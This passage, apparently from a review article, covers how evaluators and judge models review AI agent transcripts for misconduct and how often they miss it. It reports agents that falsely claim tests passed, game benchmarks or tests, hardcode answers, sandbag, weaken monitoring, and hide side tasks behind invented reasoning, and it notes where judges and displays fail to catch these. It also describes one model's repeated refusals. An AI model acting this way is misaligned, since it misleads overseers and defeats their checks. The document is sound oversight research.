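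The combined view showed the overall shape of the run. The run began with a long period of setup, during which the human operator often stepped in to sort out permissions. Later the agent alternated between drafting its manuscript and reviewing it. Those two activities took about three quarters of the 14.5 million tokens, a count that also includes new input. Devising solutions took about 22,000 tokens. Only 2 of the 580 outputs were labelled "Hypothesising", and none were labelled "Analysis design".

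Pilditch and colleagues offer two explanations for the missing hypotheses. The agent may have formed very few, or the scanner may have missed them because each output could have only one label. The scanner's coverage may also explain the gap, because its labels apply only to the main agent, which produced 11% of the tokens. In both outputs labelled "Hypothesising", the main agent handed the work to a sub-agent. Any hypotheses that a sub-agent formed on its own would not appear in that layer, and neither would its misconduct. If a sub-agent invented a result, the layer would show only a marker describing the sub-agent's assignment.

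The most useful lead for an evaluator concerned with honesty came from checking references against public registries of publications. Of the 46 references in the agent's paper, 18 had no match of any kind. The original human paper on the same question cited 69 works, and only 4 had no match. A missing match doesn't prove that the agent made up a source, as Pilditch and colleagues point out, but the check gives a reviewer 18 specific references to look up.

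The same judge labeled every output five times to measure consistency. It gave the same research label all five times for 474 of the 580 outputs (82%), and the timeline shades the outputs whose labels varied. The shading shows readers which labels to distrust, but five runs of one model can all make the same mistake. Transect's built-in checks warn when average agreement falls below 0.80 or rises above 0.95, apparently because a judge that always agrees with itself may be responding to a category's name rather than the evidence.

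### What evaluators have found with such tools

A tool's design documents show what a reader can see and access, and a case study by its makers shows that someone used it to find a real problem. Neither shows how many problems readers miss, or whether they would miss more without the tool. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that their own case study gives no controlled estimate of time saved, findings missed or decisions improved. Evaluators' reports of their findings have the same limitation, but they do show the range of conduct that assisted review can uncover.

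For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues collected 21,730 runs across nine tests and used language models to help inspect the logs. They found previously unreported behaviour: some agents searched for the test on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task, and others misused credit cards while booking flights.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a panel of judge models that received each transcript with its score, the intended solution, and a rubric of known cheating risks that included an "other" category. In Cybench runs, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle by looking up the answer online, and one involving o3. Across 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, o3 read a newer version of the code in two cases, and o4-mini passed five tasks with changes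 that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the problem.

People confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported, so precision on those cases should be high. Recall is less certain, and CAISI accepts that the tool may have missed some cases. One possible reason is that the tool reported a detection only if the judges' average confidence was at least 5 out of 10. If one of three judges spots something subtle and gives it a 9, while the other two see nothing and count as 1, the average is 3.7 and the tool doesn't report the case. CAISI averaged the scores to reduce the effect of occasional mistakes by a single judge, which is reasonable, but averaging can also exclude subtle cases, where one judge is most likely to be right alone.

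CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" judges that flag, for example, any internet search, and then cutting back the false alarms by hand. CAISI worked this way while developing its rubric, and it also used cases where the judges disagreed to find unclear rules. Telling the judges the intended solution made them much more reliable, especially on security puzzles, where an unusual route to the answer can look like cheating.

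Cheating of this kind usually leaves a recognisable action in the log. False claims of success are more like what happened in the billing run, and *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* shows that evaluators can search for those too. Besides these false claims, Transluce's judges looked for agents that weakened monitoring or review without permission. They found severe cases in 1.9% of the *SWE-chat* transcripts and in almost none of Transluce's own transcripts. Like CAISI, Transluce knew what it was looking for and wrote detailed criteria for it.

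UK AISI started its study of 6,390 transcripts with less specific questions and simpler methods. Its researchers read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noticed that one model, B4, kept refusing. They then plotted the length of every transcript, which revealed a cluster of runs around 800 messages long. They also counted tool calls and found that B4 had used the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The plots and counts needed no judge model and covered every transcript, while the later scans with a language model covered only a subset. For readability, the researchers treated the results of those scans as accurate.

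This approach worked well for refusals, because a model that repeats an apology hundreds of times produces an unusual length and count. It would almost certainly have missed the billing run. That run passed its test, so it would not have been in the sample of failures, and its length of 212 messages is ordinary. The language model scans were run on the agents' commentary one message at a time, without the commands, so they could not have checked the claim about the full test suite against what the agent ran.

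UK AISI's two accounts of this study also show how shortening a report can change a finding. In the full post, 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of another model's, B5's, contained a stock refusal, and 31% of B5's contained a notice about violating the developer's usage policy. In the shorter account, UK AISI describes one agent that refused in 10% of its attempts and "another" that triggered the policy detector in 30%. The shorter account appears to split B5's two problems between two agents, and it omits the refusal rate of B4, the model that refused most.

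## Experiments on reading agent transcripts

Researchers can test a transcript display by showing people the same agent runs in different formats and counting what they miss. Several groups published such tests in 2026, mostly with 20 participants or fewer. The participants were programmers, computer scientists and employees of technology firms. A brief search of the preprint server arXiv found no test with AI safety evaluators as participants, though one may exist elsewhere.

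Some of these tests measure how quickly people find a fact that the experimenter asks for, and others measure whether people notice an error that nobody has pointed out. A few only record how much people say they like the display. Noticing errors unprompted matters most for catching subtle misalignment, but researchers have measured it least.

### Errors that people missed in a step list

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a program in which an agent browses the web and runs code for a user. Its standard display lists every step the agent takes and summarises each group of steps. A second panel shows the browser, live or in screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

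In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they had to leave each run and come back to it. Leaving aside attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together ended with a wrong result in:

- 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online cart
- 5 of 10 attempts to list a recipe site's tuna appetizers
- 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes.

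In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent wrote that there were three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a 2025 study with 22 participants, reports a similar difficulty with this common split-screen layout, which forced people to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions.

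The agent's most common error in the aquarium task was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it. This happened in six runs. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, which affects the price. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

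Some participants noticed a problem but accepted it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another received five of the six tuna recipes and called that "probably good enough". That standard is probably fine for someone planning dinner, but an evaluator who applied it would leave real findings out of a report.

Eight of the 12 either concentrated on the final answer or looked further only when something in it seemed wrong. Reviewers who work this way would miss the problem in the billing run, because its closing claim looks fine. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that coding agents' closing reports refer to only about one action in eleven, so the final answer is also a weak basis for judging a run.

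This first study had no second display for comparison. Its error counts also combine the agent's mistakes with the reader's, so they can't show how much the step list contributed to the errors.

### Three ways to shorten the log

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter displays. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The cited summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. For a train ticket, one requirement might be that the search covered only Fridays. The full step list remained available in a side panel.

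Participants judged finished runs on questions from AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, and could mark the output as correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. Eight of the 12 had also taken part in the first study.

| Display | Right verdicts on wrong outputs | Right verdicts on correct outputs | Average time, wrong outputs | Average time, correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 427 seconds | 320 seconds |
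| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 294 seconds | 574 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 542 seconds | 492 seconds |

The percentages for wrong outputs correspond to 9, 12 and 15 right verdicts out of 23, so the best and worst displays differ by six verdicts. Each display also had its own three tasks, two with wrong outputs and one with a correct output. If the requirements list had the easier tasks, it would look better than it is. The times suggest that the tasks did matter, because the cited summary was the fastest display for wrong outputs and the slowest for correct ones, and it is hard to see why a summary would cause that. Participants were also thinking aloud and typing explanations while being timed.

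In their explanations, six participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done the same. Four participants, including three of those six, took the presence of supporting evidence as a reason to believe a wrong answer.

A flowchart encourages the first mistake because it shows which steps the agent took but not how well it did them. A flowchart of the billing run would probably go from finding the bug to editing the code, running the tests and reporting back. Every box would be accurate, and the steps would be in the order a good programmer would follow.

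Participants complained that the requirements list separated facts from the context of the run. They went back to the full log eight times when using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the cited summary. This drawback may have improved the list's results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest testing whether this sort of difficulty makes people think harder. If it does, people could find errors less well with a display that has every answer on one screen than with one that requires them to check the source.

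### A checklist linked to the log

The interface in the third study showed the requirements and assumptions on the same screen as the full step list. Each item had icons that linked to the relevant text or screenshot. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant its status was unknown, and a red cross meant something contradicted it.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with this display and four with a copy of the standard one. Half of the outputs were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks and their order across the two displays, which removes the main weakness of the second study. Participants judged whether each output was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, with a soft limit of five minutes per run.

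Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. For two separate sets of measurements, the formula is

g = (M_new − M_old) / s × (1 − 3 / (4(n_new + n_old − 2) − 1))

Here M_new and M_old are the two averages, s is the pooled standard deviation, and n_new and n_old are the numbers of measurements. The last factor corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. The researchers followed the convention that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

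When participants caught a wrong output, they took 270.8 seconds on average with the standard display and 229.6 seconds with the new one, with 13 such cases for each display. The pooled standard deviation was about 61.7 seconds, so the difference of −41.2 seconds is −0.67 standard deviations, or −0.65 after a small-sample correction of 0.968 (95% confidence interval −1.54 to 0.12). The data are consistent with either a large time saving or none. Across all outputs, the new display saved about 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

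Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% (g = 0.18, interval −0.52 to 0.94), a difference of two verdicts in 48. Neither involved catching an error. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and confidence averages.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average confidence after catching a wrong output | 3.54 | 4.23 |
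| Average confidence after accepting a wrong output | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Average confidence after accepting a correct output | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong outputs with each display. They were more accurate with the new display only because they accepted two correct outputs that participants had rejected with the standard one.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that accuracy may have been similar because participants could use the web freely and many did the task themselves. Evaluators can seldom repeat a long run to check it, so the choice of display could matter more to them. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and to miss errors elsewhere in the run.

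The study provides limited evidence about a working tool because the researchers filled in the checklist by hand, following the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly said it had met a requirement, the requirement got a green tick. A checklist made this way for the billing run could tick "run the full test suite" because the agent said in its closing message that the suite passed. Someone who compared the requirement with the command would enter a red cross, and the reader would see the problem immediately. The same layout could therefore hide or expose the false claim, depending on the evidence behind the ticks.

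### Confidence and accuracy

The largest effect in the third study was on people's confidence when they accepted a wrong output, which averaged 3.64 with the standard display and 4.82 with the new one (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). Of the nine intervals that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, only this one excludes zero, and only barely. It is based on 11 missed errors with each display, and the same person could contribute several. The result is a good reason to measure confidence in future tests, but weak evidence that this display causes overconfidence.

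With the standard display, people who accepted an output were less confident on average when it was wrong (3.64) than when it was correct (5.05). With the new display, their average confidence was about the same whether the output was wrong (4.82) or correct (4.71). A team using the standard display would probably have caught many of the missed errors by sending its least confident verdicts to a second reader, but with the new display, confidence would probably not have helped the team choose which verdicts to recheck.

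The green ticks may be responsible, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. One participant objected that a tick makes the system look completely certain. The links could also have contributed, because a reader who has followed six of them to real evidence has done some checking, even if the error is elsewhere.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study of live programming, provides better evidence that people can be confident and wrong. Its 36 participants each used a coding agent for six Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

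Participants resolved the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43 (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they left the defect unresolved as when they resolved it (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first round of three tasks, and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second).

People were somewhat better at judging how carefully they had looked. On average, they rated their thoroughness at 4.14 for the defects they caught and 3.49 for those they missed. The ratings were informative when compared with the same person's other ratings, but people who usually gave high ratings were not more careful overall. Instead of asking reviewers how sure they are, an evaluation team might therefore learn more by asking which transcripts they checked less thoroughly than usual.

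Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of reading would have revealed the defects they missed. Participants also typed less continuously when they caught the defect, which would fit with stopping to read and think.

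A recent failure seems to make people more watchful, though perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for each task's average. Participants also caught more defects in the second round (18 of 35) than in the first (10 of 36). Seeing their first results may have helped them, but so may the extra practice.

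Beginner programmers caught 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect on how many defects people caught. If the same holds for transcript review, someone who knows how test suites work may be more likely to catch the billing agent than someone who uses agents every day.

These participants were writing software rather than reviewing a finished transcript. The silent defects still resemble the billing run more closely than most of the material in display experiments does, because the automatic check passed and nothing on the screen suggested a problem.

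### Looking up facts and explaining known failures

Several newer displays do much better than the checklist in tests that ask people specific questions. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a chain of icons. Larger icons mark actions that took longer, and failed actions appear in red. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions, each about an excerpt from a real coding session. They saw five excerpts in VibeTrace and five in the ordinary terminal log of OpenCode, the agent that VibeTrace builds on.

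Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the log. They also answered faster with VibeTrace, taking 44.0 seconds per question instead of 99.7. Both differences were statistically significant.

Participants answered questions about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Someone who has to locate an error already knows that there is one, and red icons on failed commands show where to start. The billing run has no failed commands, so it would have no red icons to guide the reader.

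Yan and colleagues observed such a display directing one expert user's attention. He was looking at a run in which an agent had compared two interface techniques but failed to produce the web page he wanted. He noticed three red icons, clicked on each, and decided that the first error had done no harm. For the other two, he read a summary at the last icon, which traced them to a missing file-writing tool. This was a quick and sensible way to diagnose a failure that the display had already marked, but it is little evidence of how he would do with a run that ended in a plausible page and no errors.

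Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, found a similar advantage with eight participants. Their tool shows a run as a feed of events, a chart of how the agent spent its time, a list of files and a terminal view. Each participant reviewed one run in AgentGUI and another in the Hermes Dashboard, the agent's own viewer, and answered 14 or 15 questions about each. They took an average of 90 seconds per question in AgentGUI and 145 in the Dashboard, a saving of roughly 13 minutes per run.

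Accuracy was 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though the dashboard's average would be about 84% without a single score of 50%. The quiz included guidance on where to find the relevant information. This was a reasonable way to keep unfamiliarity with the software from affecting the results, but it removed most of the searching that an evaluator has to do.

Zhao and colleagues came close to testing whether readers notice misconduct. In one of their four runs, the agent had to improve a prompt for answering medical exam questions. It wrote the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, against its instructions, and scored 100% on those questions but 42% on the real test. In another run on the same task, the agent caught itself doing this and rewrote the prompt. Four participants read the run with the cheating, two in each tool. Zhao and colleagues scored their quiz answers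 but did not test whether they would have noticed the cheating without the quiz. An open question beforehand, such as whether the agent had done anything improper, would have given some evidence, although four readers are too few to compare the two tools.

*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) tested whether people could explain why a run had failed. Participants read one run as a raw log, one with an explanation from a general-purpose language model, and one in a purpose-built display with a diagram, an explanation and recommendations. Technical users identified the root cause 42% of the time with the raw log, 68% with the general-purpose model's explanation and 89% with the purpose-built display. For non-technical users, the figures were 18%, 52% and 76%. Confidence was also highest with the purpose-built display, so a display can raise confidence and accuracy together. But every run in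 the study was a failure, and the explanations described what had gone wrong. A model's explanation of an apparently successful run may not mention anything suspicious.

These results are useful for one part of an evaluator's work, checking transcripts that a scanner has flagged. The evaluator has to find the passage, read what came before it and decide whether the flag is correct. Faster lookup should help with that and let a team confirm more cases in a week. Of the four steps from a bad run to a reported one, it mainly helps with opening a passage and recognising a problem that something else has already flagged.

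For some displays, the only evidence is what users think of them. Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TraceView*, asked five computer science researchers to try a tool that breaks a repair agent's run into thoughts, actions and results, and connects them in a graph with labelled lines. A label can indicate, for example, that the agent misinterpreted or ignored a test result. Participants gave the tool a median rating of 5 out of 5 for being more efficient than raw logs and for making runs easier to scan. Their ratings for whether the graph made sense without guessing ranged from 1 to 5. Sajadi and colleagues wanted feedback on the design and did not measure how quickly participants worked or whether they detected faults.

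TraceView's labelled lines connect items only within a step or between neighbouring steps. That works when an agent misreads an error message and then makes the wrong fix, but the lines would not connect the three distant passages that a reader of the billing run has to compare.

Experts also preferred the display in *Graph of Trace* (2026), giving it an average of 4.43 for how easily they could follow an agent's work, compared with 2.51 for raw dialogues, logs and source code. These ratings are useful because people avoid tools they dislike, but they are hard to interpret as evidence about missed errors. In the second Magentic-UI study, participants liked the full step list least overall, although those who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first. Among the three shorter displays, participants' preferences followed the order of accuracy.

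### Supervising an agent during a run

Unlike reviewers of finished transcripts, people who supervise an agent as it runs can prevent its actions. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of supervision with 48 participants and agents that operated live websites. They compared four strategies that differed in how people delegated work to the agent and how closely they stayed involved.

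The choice of strategy affected how often people encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions by the agent, but they did not improve people's ability to stop such actions, once visible, as much. No strategy received the best participant ratings on every measure, and the clearest differences were in how much people trusted the agent.

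The benefit of planning doesn't carry over directly to transcript review, because the agent has already acted. The difficulty people have in responding to a problem they can see is more relevant. Chen and colleagues found that whether people intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment required their judgement. A transcript reader faces the same difficulty at message 141, where skipping the refund tests looks like a routine choice.

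This result is also a reason not to judge a review tool by how much of the transcript it makes accessible. A tool could show a reader every bad passage, and the reader might still not report most of them. Labels such as "the agent changed the scope of a required test" might help by making clear what the reader has to decide, but Chen and colleagues did not test such labels on finished transcripts.

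### Applying the results to safety evaluators

Safety evaluators may do better than these participants, since they know more about how agents fail and have reason to be suspicious. The effect of programming skill in Dissanayake and colleagues' study also suggests this. But evaluators' material is harder because problems are rarer in it. Half of the outputs in the third Magentic-UI study and two thirds in the second were wrong, while only one in 500 transcripts contains misconduct in the earlier example of 10,000. An evaluator who has read a hundred clean transcripts has less reason to keep looking than a participant who finds an error in every second run.

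The experimenters' questions also differ from an evaluator's. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants whether the result was correct. A participant could correctly answer yes for the billing run and never notice the false claim about the tests. The rate at which participants caught wrong answers, 13 of 24, is therefore not an estimate of how often people would catch dishonest reporting. That rate could be too high for misconduct that leaves the result intact, or too low for an agent that openly discusses breaking a rule.

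Nearly all the faults in these experiments were ordinary mistakes, and the agents made no attempt to hide them. Concealment would be a particular problem for displays that rely on the agent's own account. If an agent gives a false but harmless-sounding reason for opening a confidential file, a summary of its reasoning will probably repeat that reason. A display that shows only the commands would leave out the false reason, but the reader would have to work out why the agent opened the file.

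The samples are also too small to rule out moderate improvements. Suppose readers catch 54% of bad runs with one display and 70% with another. A study would need about 140 judgements of bad runs per display to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The third Magentic-UI study had 24 per display. With that sample, readers would have to catch about 88% of bad runs with the better display for the study to have the same chance of detecting a difference. Both figures assume independent judgements, and a study in which each person reads several runs would need a somewhat different calculation.

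Transcripts suitable for a trial with evaluators already exist. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) describes a test with 50 runs of an office agent. In 25 of them, the agent planned a malicious side task in a hidden scratchpad and showed invented, innocent reasoning instead. The other 25 contained no side task. All the readers were language models, which rated each run from 0 to 10 for signs of harmful or misaligned behaviour.

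Human evaluators could read the same runs and answer an open question about whether anything was wrong. If 12 evaluators each read all 50 runs, half as raw logs and half in another display, they would make about 150 judgements of dishonest runs per display. Each run is 5,000 to 10,000 tokens long and would take roughly 15 to 30 minutes to read in full, so each evaluator would need 12 to 25 hours.

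## Measurements of what summaries and labels leave out

Evaluators have often read the agent's self-report, a summary or a label before they open a transcript. Researchers have checked how complete and accurate such texts are by comparing them with the records they describe. These comparisons don't measure how many problems evaluators miss, because an evaluator who also reads the transcript may find what the summary left out. For example, if the summaries of 100 bad runs left out the misconduct in 90, evaluators who read only the summaries would miss all 90. Evaluators who opened every transcript and recognised the problem 65% of the time would miss about 32 of them.

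### How much of a run the self-report covers

In September 2026, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich published a study of 5,851 coding sessions from *SWE-chat*. They compared the agent's final message to the user with the log of its tool calls, which the software records automatically. A language model split each final message into separate claims. Fixed rules then matched claims that named a file or command to the log, and a judge model handled most of the others. The first measure is omission, the share of actions that no claim refers to:

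omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

Across the 5,115 sessions with usable records, self-reports omitted an average of 90.6% of the agent's actions.

Some omission is inevitable. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, and a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The matching method adds to this, because each claim can match only one action. "I updated the config files" counts as one action even if the agent edited ten files. Four claims can therefore cover at most 4 of 59 actions, or 6.8%, however well the agent chooses them. (The average is higher because some sessions were short.)

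Omission also does not measure whether the report is honest. If the billing run had 100 tool calls, its closing message would match at most two of them, the edit and the test command, for an omission of 98%. The command that skipped the refund tests would count as covered, even though the report describes it falsely. Omission would still be 98% if the agent had added that it skipped those tests.

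The second measure, recoverability, is how well someone could reconstruct the log from the report alone. A model read only the report and listed the actions it implied, using six types such as reading, writing and running commands. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich scored the list against the log with F1. If l and r are the numbers of actions of one type in the log and in the list, the score is in effect

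F1 = 2 × (sum of the smaller of l and r for each type) / (total actions in the log + total actions in the list)

The mean F1 was 0.20 and the median 0.14. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich take the mean to show that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log, but that is a loose reading, because if everything on the list were correct, an F1 of 0.20 would mean recovering only 11% of the actions. The score also depends heavily on length, so the low scores mostly reflect how short the reports are. A list of four correct actions for a log of 59 gets 2 × 4 / 63, or 0.13, which is close to the median.

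The omission rate in agents' self-reports was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, after adjusting for the length of the session and the report. A team that chose which transcripts to read by how little their self-reports covered would therefore do little better than chance at finding the sessions that needed correction.

### Reports that follow the plan

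Agents often state a plan before they act, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports describe the plan instead of the work. They turned the plan, the log and the report into sequences of the same six action types. To compare two sequences, they found the longest series of steps that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Call its length LCS. Then

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / (steps in the plan)

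repair = LCS(report, plan) / (steps in the report) − LCS(report, log) / (steps in the report)

Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than the log. Suppose an agent plans to read, write, then run a command, but it reads, writes and writes again, so divergence is 1/3. If its report mentions a write and a command, both steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

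Across 2,327 sessions, median repair was zero, so reports did not generally lean toward the plan. But repair rose with divergence, by about 0.08 for every 0.1 increase (regression coefficient 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.90). Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences lowered the coefficient only to 0.73.

Part of this slope is built into the definitions. If divergence is zero, the log contains the whole plan in order, so the report shares at least as many steps with the log as with the plan. Repair then cannot be above zero, whatever the agent writes. Adjusting for length doesn't remove this constraint. A better check would pair each plan and log with a report from another session and see how much of the slope remains. The 38.7% of reports that matched the plan better are still some evidence of the drift, because logs are about ten times as long as plans and should match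 a random report more easily.

The measure is also coarse. With four claims in a report, repair can only change in steps of 0.25. Many substitutions don't show up with only six action types. For example, running the full test suite and running it without the refund tests both count as commands, so the billing agent would appear to have followed its plan.

Individual cases are easier to interpret. In one session the agent reported "All tests pass," but it had never run a test. Each of the twelve actions in its log either read a file or searched the text of the test files. A simple rule could flag such a session by looking for a test command before any claim about passing tests. That rule would miss the billing run, which does contain a test command, unless it also compared the command's options with the claim.

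Agents also write summaries for themselves at context compactions, when a long run has to continue from condensed notes. These summaries can add content as well as omit it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that 1.2–2.4% of the summaries it examined contained a restriction the record didn't support, and 0.1–1.3% contained an unsupported permission. These rates are probably too low, because the two AI readers who confirmed the cases read only summaries that a rule had flagged. The paper also cites OpenAI's finding that some summaries written during training included instructions for the agent to hide failures or invent missing data as it continued. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries for this and 0.27% of another's. A reviewer who skips these summaries as repetition could miss the clearest evidence of misconduct in a run.

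### A judge model that gave agents too much credit

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, but they draw no conclusions from that figure because the judge model that assessed the claims failed their validation. To validate the judge, they checked by hand whether any action in the log supported each of 99 claims it had assessed, without seeing its verdicts.

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
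|---|---|---|
| Hand coding: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Hand coding: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge called 67% of the claims supported, and hand coding only 36%. The two agreed on 55 of the 99, but some agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 55/99 or 0.556. The chance agreement, p_e, is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own share of each verdict but assigned the verdicts at random. Both would say "supported" in 0.364 × 0.667 of cases and "unsupported" in 0.636 × 0.333, for a total of 0.455. Kappa is therefore 0.101 / 0.545, or 0.185, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

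For a reviewer, the direction of the errors matters more than kappa. The judge accepted 37 of the 63 claims that hand coding found unsupported. As a scanner for unsupported claims, it would have found 41% of them in this sample, with a precision of 79%. Because most of its flags would be correct, reviewers could easily come to trust the tool even though it missed more than half of the unsupported claims. Readers may not catch the missed claims either, since participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues missed small but important errors even when they had a list of the agent's steps.

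These figures probably overstate how bad judge models are at this task. The rules had already settled many of the easy claims, so the judge received the harder ones. The hand coding was also less clear-cut than it appears in the table. In an earlier round with a third option, 77% of the hand judgements were "partial". Removing that option turned many borderline cases into firm verdicts, and a different coder might have judged them more generously.

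Judges do much better on narrower questions. The refusal scanner built with Inspect Scout reached an F1 of 0.998, and *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.829 between Claude Opus 4.8 and a human annotator. That judge labelled 150 episodes in which an agent was already known to have cheated, marking whether the agent's reasoning acknowledged or concealed the cheating. The evidence was in one block of reasoning. Checking a claim like "All tests pass" is harder because the judge has to search a whole log for something that may not be there.

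High agreement between two judge models is weaker evidence that labels are right than agreement with human reviewers. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test that plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, judges from Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on 87–98% of runs, depending on which model had done the task. They could agree this often even if both gave agents the same undue credit, so a team still needs people to check some transcripts.

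### How well judge models detect misconduct

METR released such a set, called MALT, in October 2025. It contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, 2,690 of which people reviewed. METR used the reviewed transcripts to test how well judge models detect reward hacking, which means getting a good score by breaking or ignoring a task's rules, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can.

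METR measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen bad transcript a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best judges reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. When METR set the threshold to flag 5% of benign runs, the best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

These results mostly concern explicit misconduct. METR had only 103 examples of reward hacking that arose without prompting, and found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging. It produced the rest by telling a model to sandbag and then editing the instruction out of the model's reasoning. The edited reasoning can still include sentences as direct as "I want to sabotage this task". Hiding the reasoning from the judge made sandbagging harder to detect but made little difference for reward hacking, where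 the evidence is usually in the code. METR warns that real sandbagging might look like the work of a weaker model, in which case no single transcript would reveal it.

Judges also missed some blatant cases. In one run, an agent that had to speed up a program replaced the clock function, which cut the measured durations by a factor of 1,000. A comment in the code described the trick. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had improved the program without "mocking timers". This false denial is worse than an omission, because a reader who had wondered about the timer might well have stopped checking.

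Newer tests suggest that agent transcripts remain harder for judges than shorter texts. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly inexpensive models as judges on 5,021 examples from six datasets. Two of the datasets, MALT and a set of coding sessions called TRACE, contain long sequences of tool use. Five judges covered all the datasets. Four of them were right 88–96% of the time on the other datasets but 76–83% on these two, and the share of reward hacking they caught fell by 25 to 28 percentage points. The fifth, GPT-5 Nano, was more accurate on the two agent datasets, though it raised many false alarms overall.

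Length may not be the cause, because the datasets also differ in their tasks, kinds of cheating and labelling. Quan and colleagues left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, so the results don't cover the long runs for which evaluators most need help. Stronger judges would probably do better, but in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), GPT-5.2, a larger model, detected only 45% of the reward hacks in TRACE when it read each session alone. Models had more trouble with hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than with those visible in the form of the code. The billing run is an example of the harder kind, since skipping tests was wrong only because of what the developer asked for and what the agent later claimed.

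### How an instruction shapes the count

A judge's labels also depend on its instructions about what to count. In May 2026, Tang and colleagues published a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which they used GPT-5.4 to extract episodes of misalignment. They instructed it to "Prioritize precision over recall," to record only what it could support with quotations, and to return an empty list if nothing qualified.

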